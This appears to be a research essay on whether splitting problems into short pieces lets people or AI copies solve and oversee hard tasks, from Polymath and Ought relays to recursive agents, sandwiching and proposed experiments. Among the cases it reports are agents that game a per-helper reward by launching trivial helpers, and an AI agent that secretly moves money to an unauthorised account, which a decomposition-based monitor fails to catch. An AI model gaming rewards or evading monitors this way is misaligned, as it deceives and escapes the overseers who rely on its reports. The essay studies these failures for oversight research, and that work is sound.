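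A comment might take only minutes to write, but contributors could read the entire discussion, return to it every day and think about it in between, so they were not working in short isolated sessions. They included some of the world's leading mathematicians, such as Gowers and Terence Tao, whose comments drew on years of training. Nobody ran a comparison in which Gowers or Tao worked alone for the same total time.

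A later Polymath project dealt with gaps between prime numbers. Yitang Zhang had proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. Participants reduced this bound to 4,680, then to 246 with the help of a new method by James Maynard. The problem suited a group because people could improve separate parts of Zhang's argument and see the effect on the bound. But Zhang had found the original argument after years of working mostly alone. Several other Polymath projects did not reach their goals.

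### How far the human evidence goes

*How do Humans Overcome Individual Computational Limitations by Working Together?* (Vélez, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes a mathematical model of how people who each know very little can reach a good answer together. In the model, each person holds a single guess. For example, a thousand people might guess which of ten boxes contains a prize, with about a hundred choosing each box. A new generation then learns that one box is empty. Each newcomer asks people from the previous generation at random until they find one whose guess is still possible, and adopts it. If each generation rules out a different empty box, everybody will have the right answer after nine generations, although nobody has learned more than one clue directly.

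The method works because a guess is easy to copy and each newcomer can check it against a clue. A relay player with ten pages of half-finished mathematics had neither advantage. Vélez and colleagues noted that researchers still have no formal framework for how people divide up mental work, so nobody can reliably predict whether a real problem will resemble the boxes or the relay.

The experiments suggest that short sessions work when somebody has already divided the problem well and a worker can understand a piece quickly. They also make it fairly clear that passing on context takes a lot of time, since even a ten-minute reading question became an hour or more of work. They are much weaker evidence about what practised people could achieve. Most of Ought's early participants had only a few hours of experience, its movie-review arguments had only two levels, and the largest crowd in Aghayi's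 studies was nine developers. None of these experiments compared a trained group with a single expert, given the same total working time, on a problem that takes months, and the argument about HCH depends on that comparison.

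## What have experiments with AI models shown about splitting up problems?

AI models suit these experiments better than volunteers. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times, start each run with an empty memory, and train the model at length on one way of dividing up work. Models have completed a million-step task in tiny pieces, and have solved more problems by delegating than by working alone. But nearly all the tasks had answers that a program or an answer key could check. Splitting up the problem worked especially poorly for judging whether an AI was deceiving someone, which overseers badly need to do.

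### From puzzles to novels

In their 2018 amplification experiments, Christiano and colleagues never gave the model a correct answer to a whole puzzle. It learned only from answers that the system had put together from answers to smaller questions. It still learned to solve all five puzzles, and needed only modestly more training steps than a model trained on correct answers. It also used about twice as much computing per question, because the system had to work out each answer before the model could learn from it.

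One puzzle was to find the shortest route through a network of 64 points. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, the splitting program asked the model to suggest one. It got a second suggestion either by asking again or by picking a neighbour of x at random, then asked how far each suggestion was from y and kept the closer one. A tree of people following these instructions would never finish, because everyone would pass the same question down. A model in training can use the instructions because it starts with random guesses, and each comparison makes the next guesses slightly better. The method therefore relied partly on distillation, which a tree of questions alone could not have replaced.

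OpenAI later used decomposition with real human judgements to summarise whole novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a fixed rule to cut each book into passages. People wrote summaries of passages for GPT-3 to imitate, then repeatedly chose the better of two summaries the model had written. The model's summaries of 10 to 13 neighbouring passages were joined into a new text, and people wrote or compared summaries of that text in the same way. Three rounds of joining were enough to summarise books of hundreds of thousands of words.

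People could give this feedback without reading the whole book. If they had read it before writing or judging a summary, each example would have cost over 50 times as much. After training on only the opening part of each tree, which was one group of passages and the summary that combined them, the model could also handle the rest of the tree.

The model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books, and often left out important details or missed the broader context. One version of the model, trained only to imitate people's summaries, wrote eight sentences about Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. Two were about a woman called Laura and her cancer diagnosis, and none mentioned that Obama won the presidency. Somebody summarising a single passage can't know whether a person in it will matter later. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages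 to reduce this problem, but those don't cover what comes next.

GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it had to summarize books in pieces. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, but a person judging the summary still saves a lot of time by not reading the book.

### A million moves without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player can move only one disc at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves.

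Even a small error rate ruins such a long task. If a model gets each move wrong with probability e, its chance of making s moves without an error is (1 − e)ˢ. With one error per thousand moves on average, that chance is 37% for a thousand moves and less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵ for the full puzzle. An even chance of completing the puzzle without an error requires an error rate of no more than about one in 1.5 million moves.

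In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to complete all 1,048,575 moves of a puzzle. They made several separate calls to the model for each move. Each call received a written strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The researchers counted each answer as a vote and accepted the first one to get a set number of votes ahead of every other.

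Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run. The table shows the smallest lead that, by this formula, makes a perfect run of the 20-disc puzzle at least 95% likely.

| Errors per vote | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per move | Chance of a perfect run |
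|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4.1 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10.0 | 97.6% |

A few votes per move are enough because each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision many times less likely. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three makes a perfect run almost certain. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

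This works only if the right answer is the most likely one and the errors are not too closely linked. The model sometimes made the same mistake repeatedly on a particular position. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that these mistakes tended to come in answers that were long or badly formatted. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The researchers discarded long or badly formatted answers and asked again, which reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still took 18 rounds.

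For this kind of task, voting is cheapest when each call covers only one move. Two answers count as the same vote only if every move in them matches, and long answers rarely match exactly. With a 1% error rate, the researchers' cost formula implies that calls covering 1,000 moves each would cost over 10,000 times as much in total as calls covering one move each.

The puzzle suits this approach unusually well, however. The whole position fits into a few lines, so passing on context takes almost no effort. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one. They also split the puzzle into single moves in advance, and left open how a system would find a good split by itself. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle.

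Voting also doesn't shorten the chain of moves. Copies of the model can vote on the same move in parallel, but the system has to decide the moves in order unless it is given the later positions in advance. At one second per move, the full chain takes 12 days. When the researchers were only measuring error rates, they could test thousands of moves at once because they already knew every correct position.

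### Models that delegate to copies of themselves

In the experiments above, a person or a fixed rule chose how to split the problem. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the splits themselves. Their agent can launch a copy of itself with an empty memory, give it a subtask in ordinary language, and use whatever it returns. The copy can launch further copies, and the agent decides whether to run them one after another or at the same time.

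Training rewarded each copy for completing its own task and, in some experiments, for giving its helpers tasks that they completed. The reward was

R = s + λ × (average success of its helpers),

where s is the copy's own success and λ sets the size of the bonus. The average is important. When the researchers based the bonus on the number of successful helpers instead, the model learned to launch many of them on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Training slowed down, and after 40 rounds the success rate collapsed.

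The researchers compared trained delegating agents with trained agents that worked alone. In one test, a game, agents made an object from ingredients that they might first have to make. In another, they answered questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and in a third, they searched the web for a chain of facts. The table gives the average score for the transcripts and the percentage of tasks solved for the other two tests. Steps and times cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent succeeded, or scored above zero.

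| Task | Solved alone | Solved by delegating | Steps alone | Steps by delegating | Seconds alone | Seconds by delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, easy | 97% | 100% | 11 | 21 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Crafting, medium | 87% | 98% | 60 | 109 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Crafting, hard | 20% | 88% | 252 | 694 | 180.0 | 73.3 |
| Long transcripts | 20% | 32% | 7.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 5.2 | 121.2 | 13.3 | 233.0 |

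On hard crafting tasks, the delegating agents took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times faster. The ingredients could often be made separately, and 84% of the helpers ran at the same time as others. On web research, delegating was about 18 times slower, and under 2% of the helpers ran at the same time as others. One research question leads from a south-east Asian state to its last ruler, then to a legend about the ruler's predecessor, then to the year of a film based on the legend. Nobody can look up the film before identifying the legend, so dividing the work among helpers doesn't shorten its span.

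The delegating agent was slower on the transcripts because it divided each one among helpers that together read all of it. The agent working alone did not have room to read a whole transcript during training, so it learned to search for keywords, which was quick but inaccurate.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested agents with memory for only about 8,000 tokens, which resembles a limit on session length. With this limit, agents working alone solved 24% of the crafting tasks and none of the hard ones, while agents that delegated solved 95%, almost exactly as many as delegating agents with far more memory. The game's tasks are easy to split, though, because they consist of nested recipes, and the helper that makes a plank doesn't need to know what the plank is for.

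Letting a model delegate helps much less than training it to do so. In Lyu, Li and colleagues' *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an untrained model solved 23% of a harder set of crafting tasks alone and 26% when it could delegate. After training with Gandhi and colleagues' method, it solved 69%. Practice might make a similar difference to groups of people like Ought's volunteers.

### Rewarding a good split

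Lyu and colleagues tried to reward good splits separately from good work on the pieces. Each decision to delegate earned credit equal to

R × (smallest pieces under that decision) / (smallest pieces in the whole task),

where R is 1 if the whole task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose an agent solves a task that ends up in 20 smallest pieces. Handing a helper a part that contains eight of them earns 0.4, and handing over a trivial part that contains one earns 0.05. If the whole task fails, no decision earns anything.

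Rewarding splits helped mainly when the pieces depended on one another. The researchers built a text game in which several agents share one world, compete for the same objects and have to do some jobs in order. In this game, rewarding splits raised success from 46% to 54% on the hard levels and from 5% to 23% on the hardest, but lowered it from 93% to 85% on the medium level. It made almost no difference in the crafting game, where most reasonable splits work. Even a model trained specifically to coordinate still failed most of the hardest shared-world tasks.

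A larger part of the average gain came from teaching the model to judge its helpers' work. Before delegating a subtask, an agent wrote a list of weighted success criteria that it could not change afterwards. The same model then scored the helper's work against the list. The untrained model's criteria were little help in the shared-world game. Lyu and colleagues then trained it to write lists that gave successful attempts higher scores than failed ones, and average success rose by nine points. The finished method also made about a quarter as many calls to an outside AI judge during training as the earlier method.

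Those savings are encouraging for reducing human time, but the method relies on knowing whether the whole task succeeded. The credit for splitting measures how much work a decision handed over, not whether the list of subtasks was complete. If an agent forgot something essential in the game, the task would fail and the split would earn no credit. A forgotten question in a safety review causes no such visible failure. Lyu and colleagues left tasks that lack a reliable final check to future work.

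A way of splitting up problems that a model learns on short tasks can also work on longer ones. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained models on short tasks and tested them on versions 2 to 64 times longer. A model that read everything itself often did better on the short tasks but much worse on the long ones. A model that kept the text outside its memory and wrote small programs to send parts of it to helpers did about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones. The long tasks had more pieces, but each helper still received a short, familiar one.

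The method also transferred between subjects. After learning to find pieces of writing in a similar style, the model got better at finding similar mathematics problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many items. The results support the hope that overseers could learn to split problems on easy examples and then use the same methods on larger ones, but they don't cover larger problems that need a new kind of split.

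### Many attempts or one long one

Agents that delegate usually do more computing, so a higher success rate alone does not show that splitting is better. A fair comparison would give a lone agent the same number of steps, either in one longer attempt or in several attempts. The figures from Gandhi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what several attempts would achieve.

On hard crafting tasks, splitting probably helped beyond the extra computing it used. Delegating took 2.8 times as many steps. Giving the lone agent three attempts at each task would roughly match that. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success and a perfect checker kept any correct solution, the lone agent would solve 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the tasks, far below the 88% solved with delegation. The independence assumption is generous, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again for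 the same reason.

In web research, agents that delegated took 23 times as many steps as a lone agent. With 23 independent attempts and a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, the lone agent would solve over 99% of the questions, compared with 40% for the delegating agents. Real attempts would do much worse, and no perfect checker would be available. But the difference in computing is so large that the experiment can't show whether splitting up the problem was better than trying again or thinking for longer.

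Where a system makes its extra attempts can matter more than how many it makes. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would almost never finish, even if it restarted the whole puzzle a billion times. With three votes on each move, it finishes almost every time, using about three times as much computation as a single run. Splitting the problem lets the system repeat only the piece that went wrong, provided the pieces have clear right answers.

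Extra attempts may add little when a model has to choose between them itself. Lyu and colleagues let their trained agent make two attempts at each point in the shared-world game and keep the one that scored better on its own criteria. This raised average success from 65.1% to 67.5%. The untrained model gained nothing, because it could not reliably pick the better attempt and none of its attempts at the hard tasks succeeded.

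An older study compared short and long efforts more directly. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. METR split the agents' longer budgets into many short attempts and counted the best one, while the experts worked in sessions of up to eight hours. Those agents are long out of date, and the short attempts came from models while the long sessions came from people, so the length of the efforts wasn't the only difference. Still, the study illustrates how results from many short attempts can stop improving while those from longer efforts keep improving.

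### Ten thousand agents and one proof

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It is the largest known case of AI agents working in parallel on one famous problem.

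According to OpenAI's account, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote around 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years end to end. The real figure may be lower, since some agents may have started late or stopped early.

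On average, each of these agents wrote 13 million tokens, the length of about a hundred novels, and sent 270 messages. An agent that ran throughout would have sent a message roughly every 20 minutes and written about 48,000 tokens between messages. Each agent could therefore spend days getting to know the problem while also hearing from others. This is much closer to the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians returned to a shared discussion for weeks, than to a tree of people who each have 15 minutes.

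OpenAI has described only briefly how the agents shared the work. According to MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours*, they tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine promising ideas. This description would fit decomposition, in which the agents solved many separate parts of the problem that fitted together into a proof. It would also fit a very large search, in which thousands of agents followed ideas that led nowhere while a few found one that worked. The exchange of findings suggests some of both.

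Either way, the longest chain of steps behind the proof, each depending on the one before, took the agents no more than 88 hours. One agent working alone might have needed less than 100 years, by avoiding much of the effort that the agents duplicated or wasted.

The 88 hours also leave out earlier human work. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that they had used AI models to solve several closely related problems. According to Quanta Magazine, both they and OpenAI relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which departed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. The agents therefore started with an unusual approach that somebody else had already found, and critics of factored cognition consider inventing such an approach the hardest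 part to divide.

After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it for the proof checker Lean and verify it. People had to make sure that the formal statement expressed the right problem, but nobody had to judge whether the argument was convincing. A mistake by one of the 10,000 agents could waste time but could not get past the checker. The result is strong evidence that agents working in parallel can solve a hard problem. It is not evidence that people can supervise such an effort by judging its pieces, which matters for questions such as whether a new model is safe, where no program can check the answer.

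### Losing the purpose of a task

An AI asked to split up a question can produce sensible subtasks that no longer serve the original purpose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a study by Xu and colleagues, in which GPT-5-mini split a question about deception into subtasks about gardening.

As in the gardening case, the system got every deception question wrong after splitting it. People working without help had answered 57%, 17% and 100% of the same questions correctly in the three sets, though each set had only a handful. In another example, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini divided the agent's work into 14 subtasks on things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all of them confidently and passed none to a person, but no subtask checked whether the agent was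 acting suspiciously.

The subtasks included the subject of the conversation but left out the reason for examining it. This is less of a problem for factual questions. If the task is to name a politician who took office in the same year as two other events, the dates of those events are useful however someone later combines them. Splitting raised accuracy on such questions from 45% to 55%. But whether a payment is suspicious depends on what the agent was supposed to be doing, so someone who only checks that the payment went through won't know whether it was suspicious.

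Splitting also failed when several facts had to fit together at once. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Most of the failures were on questions that required combining several kinds of expert knowledge, such as working out a molecule's structure from its measurements and its symmetry. The model sometimes answered every piece with over 90% confidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. On some logic puzzles, it translated each person's statement into symbols but included no subtask for finding a solution that satisfied all of them, which left the hard part to a final step that nobody checked.

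Xu and colleagues suggested telling the model to write subtasks about the purpose of the review, such as whether the assistant's behaviour in one part of a conversation fits its stated goal. They also suggested showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages marked. Shi and colleagues tested a method with some of these improvements on 3,957 questions relevant to safety. This time the model was one of Google's Gemini models. It first stated the overall goal and then explained why each subtask mattered. People could edit its answers, fill in those it was unsure about, and review the final response.

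Groups of three people were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, while it rose by 11.5 points on questions Gemini got right. With the help, groups also recognised 84.9% of unsafe plans for AI-controlled robots, compared with 89.7% without it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so differences between the people in each may explain part of the change.

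The people had become less likely to correct the model, even though correcting it was the main reason for involving them. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks. In 86.5% of those sessions it left none blank, so people were mostly reviewing the model's answers to subtasks it had also chosen.

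## Which experiments could settle the question?

Researchers have proposed several tests that would provide part of the missing comparison between many short sessions and one long effort, but they have run only a few.

### Tests of dividing up a problem

In 2018, Christiano offered to test simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky disagreed. The offer didn't include the Hessian-free challenge itself, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Christiano first wanted to know more precisely which tasks Yudkowsky expected to work and which he didn't. If Yudkowsky called a task out of reach and Christiano expected it to work, the result would count against the view of whoever was wrong. Their published exchange ends without naming any such task.

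Ought had a harder test in mind, similar to Shah's differential geometry example. People with 15 minutes each would have to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook on a subject they don't know. Success would be strong evidence, because nobody could have known the answer beforehand or learned the subject in time. But Ought's experiments used programming puzzles, exam questions and reviews. Wei Dai wrote in a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and could find no later results.

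After Ought published its account of the relay, a reader suggested telling some players at regular intervals to do nothing but organise the notes. The reader expected that players would otherwise try to write code first, get frustrated, and turn to the notes only when most of their time had gone. If chains with organisers solved problems that other chains couldn't, poor notes would be part of the reason relays fail. One player remembered a group writing this strategy into its document, but Ought dropped the relay without comparing chains with and without organisers.

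Organising helps only if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose each player spends six of the ten minutes reading and four working, so five turns produce 20 minutes of work. If every fifth player only organises, the other four must each work for more than five minutes, so their reading time has to fall below five minutes. Fuller explanations may also do harm. In an experiment where people passed on strategies for using a tool, receiving a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers suspected that the theory discouraged people from experimenting.

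Brown-Cohen and colleagues called for a test of whether debates between real language models need as few checks as their theory predicts. An experimenter could choose questions with known answers, use arguments of very different lengths, and measure how much a judge must read to be right 90% of the time. In theory, going from a thousand steps to a million adds only about ten bits to what the judge must read. If the judge had to read ten times as much for the longer arguments, the theory would be a poor guide to real debates.

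With human judges, the experimenter should count decisions and minutes as well as bits. Another open question in the paper is what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works. In the proof, one debater writes out the judge's computation, which nobody can do for a human judge.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general test of oversight, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result at the end. For example, people who can't program might try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could, or people who know only English might supervise translations into French.

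Cotra expected successful methods to combine several kinds of help, including explanations from models and splitting a problem among many people. Cotra also wanted researchers to show that the human work would not have to grow much if each task took 10 or 100 times as long to evaluate. Few oversight experiments measure this growth, although whether a method is affordable depends largely on it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task well. Experts then check whether the non-experts were right. In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and start again. The aim is a method that works in the inner loop at the first attempt, because there will be no experts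 to check a model that is better than all of them.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a simplified first test, in which participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One task was to answer exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other was to answer questions in five minutes about a 5,000-word story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. With the model's help, participants scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

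The test was tiny, with five people and 100 questions for each task. The researchers also excluded one person per task who had done much better than the others without help, which left only four. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% and the others averaged 57%. The exclusions made sense, since both people had beaten the model unaided and so weren't less capable than it.

John Wentworth liked sandwiching as an experiment but thought the result was predictable, because businesses have long tried and failed to combine one person's expertise with another's knowledge of what is needed. Sandwiching can score any method of oversight against answers that the participants can't see, so another reader objected that it isn't specifically a test of splitting up problems. A sandwiching experiment therefore tests splitting up problems only if one group has to divide the work and a similar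 group doesn't.

The two groups can be equally skilled. Researchers can show one group only the abstract of a paper while the model reads all of it, then have the other group read the whole paper to find the right answers. This also makes short sessions cheap to study, because the "experts" are just people with more time.

### What to compare the results with

Bowman and colleagues' participants may have done well without becoming good at judging the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This would fit a simple strategy of answering from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise copying the model.

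That strategy can beat the model without anyone noticing a single mistake. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, whether or not the model does. The pair will be right on

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%

of the questions, ten points more than the model. If the model improves to 95%, the gain shrinks to two points, and it disappears once the model knows everything the person does. The strategy is a less likely explanation for the reading questions, where people and the model may have had different skills to contribute.

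Recchia and colleagues then chose two-option questions on specialist subjects, so that few participants would know the answers. In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have scored higher by copying them. Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had read the arguments did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

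In the larger study, 106 freelancers each had about 20 minutes to research each of 48 questions, or roughly 1,700 hours across the group. Those who received the model's research questions were right 73% of the time, and those who saw only its answer and argument were right 74% of the time. Ten more people, who used web searches but no AI, also averaged 73%. Two of these ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than almost all of the freelancers.

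The researchers also trained a model on 72 of the best searchers' research records to pass on their skill, but it did no better than a model that simply answered the questions. Splitting the questions and answers into separate facts that a web search could check didn't help either. These were short attempts with older models, so they don't show that training on human judgements fails in general.

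An oversight experiment therefore needs stronger comparisons than an unaided person. Two such comparisons are the model alone and a person who reads the answer the model chose and its argument for it, which Recchia and colleagues call open consultancy. Many debate experiments use a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time, which makes trusting the consultant look worse than it would usually be. Researchers can add a third comparison without extra participants if people record an answer and their confidence in it before seeing the model's answer. They can then calculate how well people would have done by keeping their confident answers and copying the model's for the rest.

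Experiments need to report accuracy separately for the questions that the model gets wrong. In the larger study, only 12 of the 48 questions were of this kind, so a large improvement on them could still be a small one overall. Judges who aren't told the model's answer may also guess it. For example, someone assessing whether a capable model is safe probably expects it to claim that it is, and may start out inclined to agree.

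### A design for comparing session lengths

None of these proposals tests session length directly. The following design combines them, and is a synthesis rather than anybody's published plan.

Each attempt at a problem gets 40 hours of human work in total, about as long as a competent person would need. The experimenter varies how long each session lasts and whether the sessions form a chain (like the relay), form a tree or are independent. If they are independent, each person starts from scratch, and a few people spend part of the 40 hours choosing the best result. For comparison, some people work on a problem alone for the full 40 hours.

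| Session length | Sessions in 40 hours | Time for a chain | Time for a tree | Time for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 240 | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 40 | 40 hours | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| 8 hours | 5 | 40 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |

The times are minimums, in working hours, and exclude the time spent choosing between the independent attempts. The tree for ten-minute sessions has 15 subquestions per person and two levels below the top, for a total of 241 sessions. The tree for hour-long sessions has three subquestions per person and three levels below the top, and the tree for day-long sessions has four subquestions and one level.

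The day-long chain differs from one person working for a week only because a new person takes over each morning. Comparing the two would show how much is lost when the person changes. A reader of Ought's account had wanted to separate this loss from what is lost when somebody returns to their own work after a break. Half of the chains could include people who only organise notes.

Except for those working alone, nobody should take more than one session on the same problem, because, as Wentworth pointed out, a group can always match an individual by letting one member do all the work. The independent attempts also help check whether a chain solved a puzzle only because it included someone who could solve it alone in ten minutes. If one person in a hundred can do that, 240 separate attempts have a 91% chance of including at least one such person.

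Participants should come from the same pool, be assigned to a condition at random and practise that way of working before the experiment begins. Results varied widely among the unassisted searchers in Recchia and colleagues' study, so a handful of people working alone would be a poor comparison.

The problems should include some that divide easily, some that need a concept the workers don't know, and some, such as finding a fault in a large program, where early findings change the plan. In a separate part of the experiment, workers in the same arrangements would judge finished answers, half of them wrong and some written to mislead. The experimenter would record how many correct and how many wrong answers each group accepts. A group that can't find solutions but reliably rejects bad ones could still supervise a debate or rate a model's work.

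This experiment would be expensive. Each condition would need about 97 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between solving 60% of problems and solving 40%. The nine arrangements and the people working alone would together take 38,800 hours, or about $1.9 million at $50 an hour, not counting the judging. Ought's participants, at a combined 150 hours a week, would have needed five years. The sum is small for an AI company but large for a non-profit, which may be one reason nobody has run such an experiment.

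### An exchange rate between short and long sessions

People working alone could record their best answer at intervals, which would show what share of the problems they had solved by each time. Suppose they have solved 20% after 4 hours, 35% after 10, 50% after 20 and 60% after 40. The table compares these figures with invented results for three of the other arrangements.

| Arrangement, with 40 hours of work | Problems solved | Hours one person needs for the same result | Exchange rate |
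|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of day-long sessions | 50% | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| Tree of hour-long sessions | 35% | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Tree of ten-minute sessions | 20% | 4 | 10 to 1 |

In this example, ten hours of ten-minute sessions replace one hour of continuous work. The tree can finish in as little as half an hour, though, while one person needs four hours. A developer who is short of time might accept the extra work, especially if models will later do most of the sessions. But the result doesn't show that 400 hours of ten-minute sessions would solve 60% of the problems. The group may have reached its limit at 20%, and checking that would require a larger run.

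How the rate changes with problem size matters more than the rate itself. Suppose it is 3 to 1 for problems that take one person half a day and 10 to 1 for those that take a week. If it keeps growing in the same way, it will be about 110 to 1 for a problem that takes one person two years, and the group will need 220 person-years of work, compared with 20 if the rate stays at 10 to 1. Measuring the rate at several sizes would partly answer Harth's question about whether the indivisible step grows with the difficulty of a problem, at least for the sizes tested.

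### What a failure would mean

If the ten-minute groups did badly, believers in amplification could reasonably say the groups were too small. In the comments on his *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (2020), Harth suggested to Rohin Shah that amplification might work even if nobody could ever get short-session workers to solve a textbook's hardest exercise. Shah agreed, saying he didn't expect a small number of people to solve such an exercise without extra tricks and didn't think Ought had expected it either.

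One such trick is to let software do some of the splitting. Another is to store answers so that nobody has to work out the same thing twice. If 500 workers need to know what a tangent vector is, one stored answer saves 499 sessions. According to Shah, Ought chose very hard problems because success would help make the case that amplification is safe, not to find a test whose failure would refute factored cognition.

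This makes the hypothesis difficult to refute. Shah had predicted that the relay would go badly, so its failure gave him little reason to change his mind. Wentworth objected that you could defend almost any idea by saying it might behave differently at an enormous scale, and that this possibility deserved little weight without a specific reason to expect it.

Christiano seems to have cared whether Ought's experiments failed. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more foundational research if they failed, and by 2022 he had largely done so.

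A trend across group sizes would be harder to dismiss than one bad result. If practised groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 people all got stuck at the same point, and stored answers and better software didn't help, it would be hard to see why a billion people should do better. Failure in long sessions would also be stronger evidence than failure in short ones. William Saunders argued that if overseers with between 15 minutes and a day can't make amplification work, overseers who see only a few words can't either. Success with long sessions wouldn't show that short ones can work, because people might not be able to split each session's work further.

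Researchers could also preregister their experiments, publishing their predictions and their plan for analysing the results before they start. One reader of Wentworth's essay thought that people could go on swapping real-world examples for and against factored cognition forever, and asked what preregistration would look like in this field. Wentworth answered that everyday examples provide far more evidence than experiments, at much lower cost. But people on both sides already know those examples and still disagree, whereas testing a prediction made in advance could show that one side is wrong. Preregistration would also require the list of tasks that Christiano asked for in 2018.

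### What a success would mean

How well splitting up problems works in an experiment depends heavily on who chooses the problems. Wentworth complained that an introductory AI safety course taught two papers whose good results came from easily divided tasks and splits the researchers had written in advance. An experimenter could let critics choose some of the problems, or draw them at random from finished research projects, including projects that had to change direction halfway.

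Using AI models as the workers would make the experiment far cheaper, but a model that starts each session with an empty memory still has everything it learned in training. If copies of a current model solved the differential geometry exercise in short sessions, this would be weak evidence about people who don't know the subject, because the copies would already know it. Models are better suited to measuring how much is lost when one worker hands a problem to another.

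Researchers could test whether workers who each contribute only briefly can together build up a new concept by writing a textbook on an invented branch of mathematics, with its own definitions and exercises. Neither people nor models would know the subject at the start, although the models might recognise familiar mathematics under the new names. A specialist who had spent weeks studying the book could mark the answers.
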